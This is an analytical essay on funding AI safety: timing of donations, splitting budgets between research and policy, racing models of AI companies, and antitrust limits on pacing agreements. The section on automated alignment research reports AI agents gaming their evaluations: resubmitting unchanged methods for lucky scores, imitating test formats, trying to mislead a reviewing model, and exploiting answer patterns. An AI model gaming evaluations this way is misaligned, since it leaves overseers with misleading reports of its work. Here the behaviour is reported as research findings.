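Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives in three years, when the field will have done 6,000 researcher-years of work, and a 75 percent chance that it arrives much later, when the field will have done 60,000. With logarithmic returns, an extra researcher-year now is worth

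0.25/6,000 + 0.75/60,000 ≈ 5.4 per 100,000,

in arbitrary units. An extra year of work after the early date is worth only 0.75/60,000, or about 1.3 per 100,000. Early work is therefore worth more than four times as much, even though the early date is unlikely.

More elaborate models include the same trade-off. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models philanthropists who must pay for enough research before advanced AI arrives, without knowing when it will arrive or how much research is enough. Waiting lets them earn investment returns and pay for more research in total, but AI may arrive before they have funded enough. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

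### Saving money to buy AI labour

In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought have since made a case for waiting. They expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and improve very quickly, and they discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money then. They suggest that a donor who takes advanced AI seriously could plausibly multiply her money by 10 to 100 through investment, because markets don't seem to have priced in advanced AI. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, she could also pay for thousands of AI researchers without having to hire, train or manage anyone, so a shortage of mentors would no longer limit what her money could achieve.

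MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away only 5 percent of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August 2026 reply from the funding platform Manifund, recommends 30 to 50 percent. It argues mainly that most future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as any money she saves. If she gives $1 billion this year, she might provide half of all funding. If she waits until it becomes $10 billion, everyone else's fortune will have grown tenfold too, and her share of the funding will be tiny.

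The invented numbers above show how much depends on this point. In each row of the table, the donor can spend the cost of one researcher-year now or save it until after the early date.

| What happens to money in the meantime | Value if she spends now | Value if she saves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's money grows | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Only hers grows tenfold | 5.4 | 12.5 |
| Everyone's grows tenfold, and the field does 600,000 researcher-years by the late date | 4.3 | 1.3 |

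Saving is the better choice only in the second row. The same arithmetic applies if AI makes research ten times cheaper, because other donors can buy the cheap research too. MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest for someone who expects other rich people to keep spending their money elsewhere. Whether Anthropic's founders are among those people depends on where their pledged money goes.

Manifund also argues that organisations need time to find good projects and earn trust, so money given now creates opportunities for later funding. It adds that if donors hand hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems and ask them to solve alignment, people will already have lost much of their control. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that late donors will struggle to bring in new talent in time, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. A commenter on *Reasons to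 sell frontier lab equity to donate now* expects a future shortage of attention to important but neglected projects, rather than of money.

The disagreement is narrower than the figures of 5 and 50 percent suggest. MacAskill would still fund present opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he thinks that spending now to make later giving faster and more effective will often look best. He worries that his case for waiting may fail if good philanthropy depends on learning from a sequence of real-world events, which AI labour cannot speed up. Forethought also considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, because they can put everything into the best projects available today without exhausting them.

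Part of the remaining disagreement is about values. A commenter on Manifund's reply explains that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so he cares more about improving those futures than about preventing extinction. A donor whose goal is to avoid extinction has less reason to wait, because she can't spend her savings if everyone dies first.

### Can AI do alignment research yet?

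A donor who saves for AI labour is also betting that AI will be able to do the research. Experiments in 2026 show that AI can already do this research when a computer can score the result.

In April, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels examples, and the task is to find a way to train a stronger model from those imperfect labels. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days. Their 800 agent-hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

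The agents could submit unlimited attempts and saw the score each time, so they may have fitted their methods to that particular test. Their best method still did well on new material, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human result. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' most effective method brought no significant gain when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. However, the full write-up reports that the method used in that trial had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may not have been tried there.

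In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They picked ten known faults, including deception, flattery and a tendency to seek power, and chose a small open model for each. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and had about 30 minutes on one chip to test each method. They saw their scores on several tests but never the questions. A separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further test completely hidden from the agents.

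The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up when another AI questioned the models over several turns. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

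That comparison favors the agents because each person submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the cost of chips, which is less than the $1,200 one person would earn in eight hours.

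Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit and the early version had already received some alignment training, the result doesn't mean that 60 hours of agent work can nearly replace the company's whole alignment effort.

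### Where the agents fall short

The agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues caught them doing so in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it imitated the test format or tried to mislead the reviewing model. In the April experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.

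Agents did much worse on problems without a good score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three trials at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, in which four to six agents worked for around 16 hours and produced hundreds of results. When the task was to collect evidence for an essay, the agents learned that the AI judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting nearly the same text, so the essay had barely changed after about 150 submissions. In the most successful trial, the agents reached the maximum score almost at once and went on to invent harder tests of their own, but their descriptions became so obscure that the researchers struggled to follow the work.

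People still matter most in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied the creation of new AI tests and found that humans were pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents from human ideas brought no improvement. The two results are compatible because Chen's agents were given their tests and only had to find a method that scored well.

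*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why this limit could be dangerous, even assuming for the sake of argument that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want, such as the share of coding problems a model solves. Alignment researchers want to know whether a very powerful model would misbehave if it could do serious harm, and they can't safely give it the chance. They have to rely on indirect tests, and human judgement about what those tests imply is often wrong. When people train agents to win approval for this kind of work, the mistakes that remain are the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice.

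Combining the results adds another problem, because the studies may share the same mistake. If ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly declaring a model safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and its failure would mislead every study, the chance is at least 5 percent. Copies of the same AI model probably share more assumptions than ten human teams do. A company could then release a dangerous model because many studies had convinced it that the model was safe.

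### What the experiments imply for spending now

Where good tests exist, cheap agents make hiring many people for routine searches over training methods a poor use of money. Someone who planned to fund such work could wait, or buy agent time and pay a smaller human team to check the results. How much this speeds up alignment research depends on how long the checking takes. If it takes a quarter of a researcher's time on each project, she can finish only four times as many projects, even if agents do everything else instantly and for free. Chen and colleagues also warn that some serious faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive however cheap the agents become.

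The research worth funding early is therefore whatever will let people use the agents safely later, including better tests, ways of catching agents that cheat, and methods for judging research that people can't easily check. Wen and colleagues already consider test design the main bottleneck in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues think agents must learn to do hard-to-check tasks reliably before anyone depends on them, and report little progress so far. Such research needs experienced people and may have to proceed one result at a time. A donor who saves nearly all their money for the intelligence explosion is relying on others to fund this research beforehand.

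## How should a funder divide its money between research and policy work?

A donor who decides to spend now still has to divide the money between alignment research and policy work, which includes drafting laws, advising governments, lobbying and public campaigning. If she wants to lower the risk of extinction as much as possible on average, her reason to fund both is that returns diminish. Once she has paid for the best research projects, the next one may do less good than the best policy project. Many donors who fund both call the mixture a portfolio, but she doesn't have an investor's reason for holding one. Investors buy shares in different companies so that one bad company can't ruin them. Philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt, as Coefficient Giving explains in *Worldview Diversification*, so a funder can take a gamble if its average result is better.

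### Dividing a budget when returns diminish

Suppose that each doubling of research spending lowers the risk by the same amount, a, and each doubling of policy spending lowers it by b. The donor has a budget B, spends x of it on research, and for now is the only funder. She wants to make this sum as large as possible:

a · ln(x) + b · ln(B − x)

At the best split, the last dollar does equal good on either side, so a/x = b/(B − x), which gives

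x/B = a/(a + b).

Both a and b depend on how hard alignment is, which the funder doesn't know, so she averages each over the possible levels of difficulty. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Alignment is easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Effect of research | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Effect of policy | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If alignment is easy, companies get it right anyway and neither kind of spending matters. If it is middling, research can solve it, and laws help a little by making companies use the solution. If it is hard, researchers won't solve it in time, and only laws that stop companies from building the most dangerous systems do any good. The averages are

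research: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2
policy: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0

so research gets 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent of the budget. A more pessimistic donor might give the three cases probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Research then averages 0.6 and policy 1.6, and the research share drops to about 27 percent. If returns didn't diminish, the first donor would give everything to research and the second everything to policy.

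The shift depends on policy working even when alignment is hard. Suppose the donor thinks governments would never agree to stop AI development, so that policy has no effect in the hard case. Research should then get 75 percent of the money under either set of probabilities, because both kinds of spending help only in the middling case, where research is three times as effective as policy. Donors who are equally pessimistic about alignment can therefore divide their money very differently if only one of them is also pessimistic about politics.

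*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) uses similar reasoning. Anthropic expected its research to matter most in "intermediate scenarios", where catastrophe is possible but focused work can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, it planned to collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and to sound the alarm, so that institutions could prevent anyone from developing dangerous AI. It also wanted research that would reveal which scenario we are in. That information would be valuable to the donor in the example, who would give research 75 percent of her money if she learned that alignment was of middling difficulty, and nothing if she learned that it was hard. But Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, in which case she would learn the answer too late to use it.

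The formula is reliable only to the extent that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt expects roughly logarithmic returns in any area with many separate problems, including research and lobbying for a range of related laws. His theoretical argument assumes that the problems vary greatly in difficulty, and that a problem's difficulty isn't strongly linked to how much good solving it does. The argument also fails if one success is far more valuable than all the others, as an enforceable global halt might be. For that case he uses his argument about a single problem of unknown difficulty, which also gives logarithmic returns.

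Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt mentions Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of leading contributors to scientific fields, which fitted a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in new ones. With square-root returns, the best research share is a²/(a² + b²), which is 59 percent for the first donor and 12 percent for the pessimist. The best split then depends even more on how hard the donor thinks alignment is.

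### What other people already fund

Returns diminish as total spending by all funders grows, so the formula gives the best split for the whole field. A single donor should use her money to move the field towards that split, so her own grants may look very lopsided.

Headcounts give a rough idea of the field's present split. The 2025 count found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, so research had 55 percent of the people. The first donor in the example happens to want that split, so she should give 55 percent of her own money to research and the rest to policy. The pessimist wants research to have 27 percent. At that share, 600 technical staff would be the right number for a field of 2,200 people, so she should give only to policy until it has 1,600 people, up from 500.

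Headcounts of research and policy staff leave out AI companies' spending on safety compute and their lobbying against regulation. The compute spending means research already has much more money than one would guess from staff numbers, which strengthens the case for giving to policy. The lobbying offsets some of the work that policy staff do.

A small donor with, say, $10,000 won't noticeably change the returns to research or to policy work, so she should give it all to whichever looks better at the moment. Coefficient Giving also thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to concentrate on one area.

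A donor also has to consider how other funders will react to her gift. If she gives a research group $500,000 and a large foundation then gives it $500,000 less, she has in effect paid for whatever the foundation does with the money it saved, which might be a policy grant she would never have chosen. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn and other donors, partly avoids this problem with matching pledges. Tallinn promises to match other donors' gifts at a set rate, such as two dollars for one, up to a limit, so an outside gift brings in more of his money. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund also recommended grants beyond the $34.92 million Tallinn was expected to provide, so that other donors could fill the gaps.

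### Splitting money between worldviews

Some large funders divide their money for a different reason. Coefficient Giving funds several outlooks that it finds plausible without deciding which is right, an approach it calls worldview diversification. Its four worldviews prioritise measurable help for people alive now, especially the very poor; preventing global catastrophes; scientific progress; and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving thinks there may be no common scale on which to compare them. For example, no experiment will settle a disagreement between someone who cares about chickens as much as people and someone who doesn't care about chickens at all. It therefore funds each worldview according to how credible that worldview seems overall, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard.

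Nuño Sempere's main objection to fixed budgets is that they waste opportunities that every worldview would want to take. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) considers a funder who gives each cause the same amount every year. Suppose the causes are AI safety and animal welfare. The table shows what another $1 million would achieve for each, in that cause's own units.

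| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10 | 4 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 8 |

The funder could move $1 million from animal welfare to AI safety in the first year and move it back in the second. AI safety would gain 10 units in the first year and lose 4 in the second, while animal welfare would lose 2 and then gain 8, so each would end up 6 units ahead.

Coefficient Giving could reply to this objection that the funder would need to know in the first year how the second would turn out. This is a better reply than saying that the two goods can't be compared, which fails because each side gains from the trade by its own standard. Sempere grants that finding such trades takes work, and that estimates of value are very rudimentary for causes as speculative as preventing extinction. He suggests letting the worldviews trade, or estimating how much progress in one cause is worth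 in terms of another, though he worries that an exchange rate set by bargaining would depend on who bargains hardest. He also thinks Coefficient Giving's actual method is probably more sophisticated than the one he criticises.

Fixed yearly shares are even harder to defend for research and policy. Both are meant to prevent the same catastrophe, so the funder can compare them by how much they reduce its risk, however uncertain her estimates are. Policy opportunities also come in bursts, for example when a legislature is about to vote on a major bill. A funder who reserves 45 percent for policy every year will fund weak projects in quiet years and turn down strong ones in busy years.

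### Dividing money among research ideas

The same reasoning applies within alignment research, because methods that work on current AI models may fail on much stronger ones. UK AISI says it set up the Alignment Project for this reason. Its grants cover fields as different as mathematics and cognitive science. A Stanford team, for instance, is trying to make the outcome of AI training follow a known probability distribution, so developers can predict what kind of model they will get.

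OpenAI explains its grant to the Alignment Project in a similar way. It thinks companies are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. It wants some of this work to be useful even if today's dominant methods don't scale as expected, and calls such research "uncorrelated".

Correlation between projects matters because the world may need only one method that works. Suppose two projects each have a 20 percent chance of producing one. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. If both rely on the same assumption and always succeed or fail together, the probability is 20 percent, and the second project adds nothing. Even a donor who doesn't mind risk should care, because correlation is another source of diminishing returns.

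Here too, the right split depends on who else is paying. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that today's methods will carry over to much stronger models, and that alternatives matter only if they don't. If both kinds of research are equally effective when they matter, alternatives should get 30 percent of the total. Suppose also that companies already spend $700 million on today's methods and nobody funds alternatives. Thirty percent of the combined total would be about $221 million, so a fund with $36 million, the size of the Alignment Project, should put all of it into alternatives. Alternatives may be much less likely to work, but even if they were only a tenth as effective, the fund should still give them about $30 million.

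### How funders' priorities differ

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $140 million in 2025 with only three investigators, according to The Counterfactual, a blog that has also published a plan for much larger political spending. That was about 40 percent of the $351 million Coefficient Giving reports committing to AI safety that year. The other 60 percent included security and training as well as policy.

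Tallinn's stated priorities lean more towards restricting AI. Besides speed limits and off-switches, he wants certification for data centres and laws that make developers liable for harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on independent assessors, who take these priorities into account but may recommend other work. The fund sets the size of its grants using their estimates of how much good further money would do at each organisation. Its main 2026 round came to $63.64 million, more than double the top of its forecast. Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, gave alongside Tallinn in that round, so we can compare what each man's money supported.

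| Organisation | Main activity | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Campaigning for a halt | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasting | $1,305,000 | none |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Policy research | $552,000, plus up to $274,000 in matching | none |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | $10,000 | $465,000 |
| FAR.AI | Technical research | $7,000, plus up to $97,000 in matching | $771,000 |
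| Apollo Research | Testing models for deception, and governance | $9,000 | $306,000 |
| Timaeus | Technical research | $369,000, plus up to $316,000 in matching | $144,000 |

Tallinn gave more than Moskovitz to both PauseAI and Timaeus, while Moskovitz gave far more to one of the two policy institutes. The grants therefore don't divide simply into policy from Tallinn and research from Moskovitz. Where the last column is blank, Moskovitz may already support the group through Coefficient Giving, so a blank doesn't mean he opposes it. We can't tell from any donor's list of grants how important she thinks research is compared with policy unless we know what she expected others to pay for.

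### The case for spending billions on politics

Some people think donors should spend far more on politics. The Counterfactual's 2026 plan covers the fortunes that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders may give away. It would put billions into films, advertising and organising, and billions more into lobbying and election campaigns.

The plan rests on two main arguments. The first is that alignment research can't absorb billions of dollars because too few people do it, whereas media and politics already have the staff and companies to spend such sums. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, for example, cost $1.1 billion. The second is that without legislation, companies can ignore whatever safety researchers discover. A law requiring companies to use the best safety methods available would also make past research more valuable. If companies would voluntarily adopt only half of the useful results,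 a law requiring all of them would double the benefit.

The second argument is fairly strong, but the first shows only that politics can use up a lot of money. The blog's example of a documentary, *The AI Doc*, had an Oscar-winning director and good reviews but sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States. The blog attributes the low sales to distribution and contrasts the film with *The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix showed to 100 million households. That may be right, but then donors could spend heavily on a film without knowing whether anyone would watch it. The plan also includes paying senior researchers $500,000 to $1 million a year to leave capability work. Hiring a thousand would cost $500 million to $1 billion a year, so research could absorb much more money if enough of them were willing to move.

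The blog's figures for opposition spending also suggest a smaller political budget. It puts the AI industry's federal lobbying at $105 million in 2025, one industry-backed campaign fund at $125 million, and Meta's spending on state elections at $65 million. Matching all three would cost $295 million. On the safety side, the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, spent $310,000 in 2025, and Anthropic gave $20 million to another group, Public First. If returns are logarithmic, raising a $310,000 budget to $3.1 million does as much good as raising $31 million to $310 million, at a hundredth of the cost. These figures are good evidence for spending the first tens of millions of dollars, but much weaker evidence for spending billions more.

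Opponents can also respond to policy spending by increasing their own. If influence depends on each side's share of total spending, safety groups that match the industry's $105 million have half the influence, but their share falls to a third if the industry then doubles its budget. Alignment research has no opponent who tries to undo its results, although companies can use some of those results to build stronger models.

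The blog's case also rests partly on harms other than extinction, such as the use of AI in military targeting and immigration enforcement. Laws on those subjects may be worth having, and campaigns about them may bring in allies. But a donor who wants to prevent extinction should count these laws and campaigns only as far as they make laws on frontier development more likely.

### Why it is hard to tell whether policy work succeeded

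A donor can usually see what a research grant produced, because the researchers publish their method and other people test it. She knows who invented the method and whether it worked in the tests, though not how much it lowered the risk of extinction.

The funder has much less evidence for judging policy work. The Counterfactual, a blog, notes that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, raised its lobbying budget sevenfold in 2025, to $4.97 million. Afterwards the Trump administration loosened export controls on chips, and Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for chips. The blog takes this as evidence that lobbying works, but Nvidia was one of many companies lobbying on AI, and the administration might have made the same decision without Nvidia's lobbying.

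Even a very good policy campaign would be almost impossible to recognise from its results. On the optimistic logarithmic estimate of research returns, spending $20 million on research lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. If a law would lower the risk by 2 points, a $20 million campaign for it would do as much good as the research if it raised the law's chance of passing by 2 points, say from 30 to 32 percent. The funder will see the law pass or fail only once, and she can't tell from either result whether the campaign made the difference. To measure an effect that small, she would need data on thousands of similar bills.

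Credit is also hard to divide among groups. If a law needed the work of all five organisations that campaigned for it, each can truthfully say that the law would have failed without it, and a donor who adds up their claims will count the same success five times. If any one of the five would have been enough, the law would still have passed without any single one of them, even though it would have failed if nobody had campaigned.

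Donors will give too little to policy work if they fund only results they can verify, and too much if they believe every group's account of its victories. They can look for smaller signs of influence, such as whether legislators used a group's draft text or asked for its advice again, and whether the bill's opponents thought the group mattered.

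## Would competing companies pay for enough safety research, and who should pay for more?

AI companies have much more money and compute than donors do, and they have a selfish reason to spend some of it on safety, since a catastrophe would destroy them too. But a company's own loss is a tiny fraction of the total harm. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, so removing a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth about $15 billion to its shareholders. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per person, removing the same risk is worth $33 trillion to 330 million Americans, or 2,200 times as much. The shareholders would also be protecting their own lives, but at Jones's figure that adds only $1 billion for every ten thousand of them.

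The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a typical market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, hard to trace or spread over many people.

Even so, a large company could gain from paying for a lot of research. Under the optimistic estimate of research returns, alignment needs between 3,000 and 3 million researcher-years, and solving it removes a 20 percent risk of extinction. At $500,000 each, extra researcher-years would be worth their cost to Anthropic's shareholders until the world's total reached about 87,000. A government that valued each American life at $10 million would keep paying until the total reached 3 million. If companies shared their findings, a second and third company of the same size wouldn't raise the total above 87,000, because each would stop paying at that point. Each would also prefer that the others paid for the research.

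On that estimate, Anthropic should spend far more on safety than the roughly $710 million a year that its safety compute seems to cost. But the estimate leaves out competition. A company can't use the same chips for safety research and for keeping up with its rivals at the same time.

### A race between companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which slows it down but lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every company no matter which one causes it.

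Each company chooses the split between safety and speed that is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do. A company with no rivals loses only time by being careful. If it has a rival, it can also lose the prize, so it moves resources from safety to speed, and the rival has the same reason to do so. As more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

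With enough companies in the market, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that winning is worth 100 if nothing goes wrong, that doom costs every company 300, and that the chance of doom is 30 percent whoever wins. A company on its own would expect

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20

from building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. Now suppose there are four equally good companies, and one of them is thinking of dropping out while the others race on:

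stay in: ¼ × 70 − 90 = −72.5
drop out: −90

Dropping out gives up a chance at the prize without reducing the danger, so all four stay in, although each would be better off if nobody raced. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school. In the same article, Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want industry-wide rules, because common limits would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

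More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of companies. When there are few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because the companies spend part of them on safety, but in a crowded market they make doom more likely. Restricting every company's access to chips in a small market could therefore make the eventual AGI less safe, even though it would delay AGI.

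There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices earned players more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Players took more risks when they were behind. The setback hurt only the player who took the risks, so the experiment tested the effect of rivalry but not the temptation to endanger others.

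### How much a company gives up by waiting

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large a safety gain a company would want before accepting a month's delay. In his model, three companies each choose how much compute to put into capability research. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to progress before each stronger model arrives. A catastrophe at one company destroys all three. Half of the industry's value is a prize that only one company can win, and arriving early improves a company's chances.

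Let V be the proportional rise in everyone's chance of survival if the whole industry waited one more month. A single company controls only one of N development programmes, so its own waiting achieves V/N. It pays for the delay in two ways. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs r. It also becomes less likely to win, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds. The company waits only if

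V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so the right side is about 8.3 percent. If a common rule delayed all three companies together, none would fall behind the others and the industry would get the full benefit, so waiting would be worthwhile whenever V was at least r, or 0.25 percent. Suppose the chance of survival is 25 percent. A racing company would wait a month only if an industry-wide delay of that length would raise the chance to about 27 percent. Under a common rule, a rise to 25.06 percent would be enough.

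In Gan's scenario, racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies themselves, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. If the racing risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and he sets κ, the strength of competition, to produce that result. His results therefore can't show how strong competition really is.

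Gan also removes the causes of the race one at a time. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If speed still mattered but each company took into account all the danger its own research added, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Liability law would struggle to achieve even this smaller reduction, because nobody can sue after an extinction.

One careful company accomplishes little by itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow a company that convincingly commits to safety. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small, they speed up when one company slows a little.

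### When rivals can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment and respond to each other. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. AI is harmless as long as its capabilities stay within what that knowledge can handle, and the danger grows as the leading company gets further beyond that limit. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

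The companies race if the danger is small, but if it is large they hold back out of self-interest, and the leader stops to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, so two companies will get whichever one they both expect.

A high shared risk estimate could therefore produce restraint without any law. This result is more optimistic than that of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, whose companies can't react to one another during the race. But it requires each company to see the other's progress. If companies can hide their strongest AI systems until release, a company that races ahead gains a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to maintain. The executives must also believe that the danger is large, and the model includes only the profits they would lose.

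### Can better safety tools make companies race faster?

Safety research lowers the danger at any given speed, but companies may respond by speeding up. Gan models this by making safety research 25 percent more productive. If the companies didn't react, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But with less danger, they gain less from a month's delay, so they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the productivity improvements he tries, this speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk that would otherwise occur.

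The research is still worthwhile, since at least about two thirds of the benefit remains. A funder who ignored the companies' response would overestimate the benefit of her grant by up to about half, because she would expect a benefit of 100 when the real one was 66.

Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite effect. When safety knowledge improves quickly, companies that keep pace with it can still advance quickly, so restraint costs them less profit and is easier to sustain. The two results differ partly because companies in Gan's model choose one constant share of compute for capability research and can't adjust it as safety improves. If companies can watch each other and adapt, better safety tools might reduce racing. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that a race remains possible whenever safety progress is slower than the companies' top speed.

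### The antitrust obstacle

If every company would prefer a slower race, they could try to agree on one, but American law makes this risky. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a promise among competitors to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, can prohibit. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such promises.

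On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argue that companies harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would require (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but in the race models, a company has the least reason to choose that kind of restraint.

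Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting the work. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether a set of public statements amounts to an agreement.

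Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect leading companies from new competitors. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks as a model. That policy reassured companies exchanging technical warnings, but it does not cover agreements on the pace of development.

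Companies can share safety findings with fairly little antitrust risk, but Felstead (2025) worries that fear of investigation deters useful joint testing and pooling of resources (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A joint promise to move a fifth of all compute into safety would be riskier, because companies would be agreeing to leave less for products and new models. If a legislature set the same rule for every company, they wouldn't need such an agreement.

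Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects it won't change their reasons for racing.

### Pledges and budget targets

In 2023 OpenAI made the best-known voluntary promise about compute, pledging 20 percent of what it had secured up to then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Less than a year later, in May 2024, it disbanded the team doing this work when the team's two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of its compute that goes to safety, so outsiders can't check how much of the pledge it kept.

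A company could keep such a promise and still give safety a small share of its compute. If its compute grew tenfold after the promise, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

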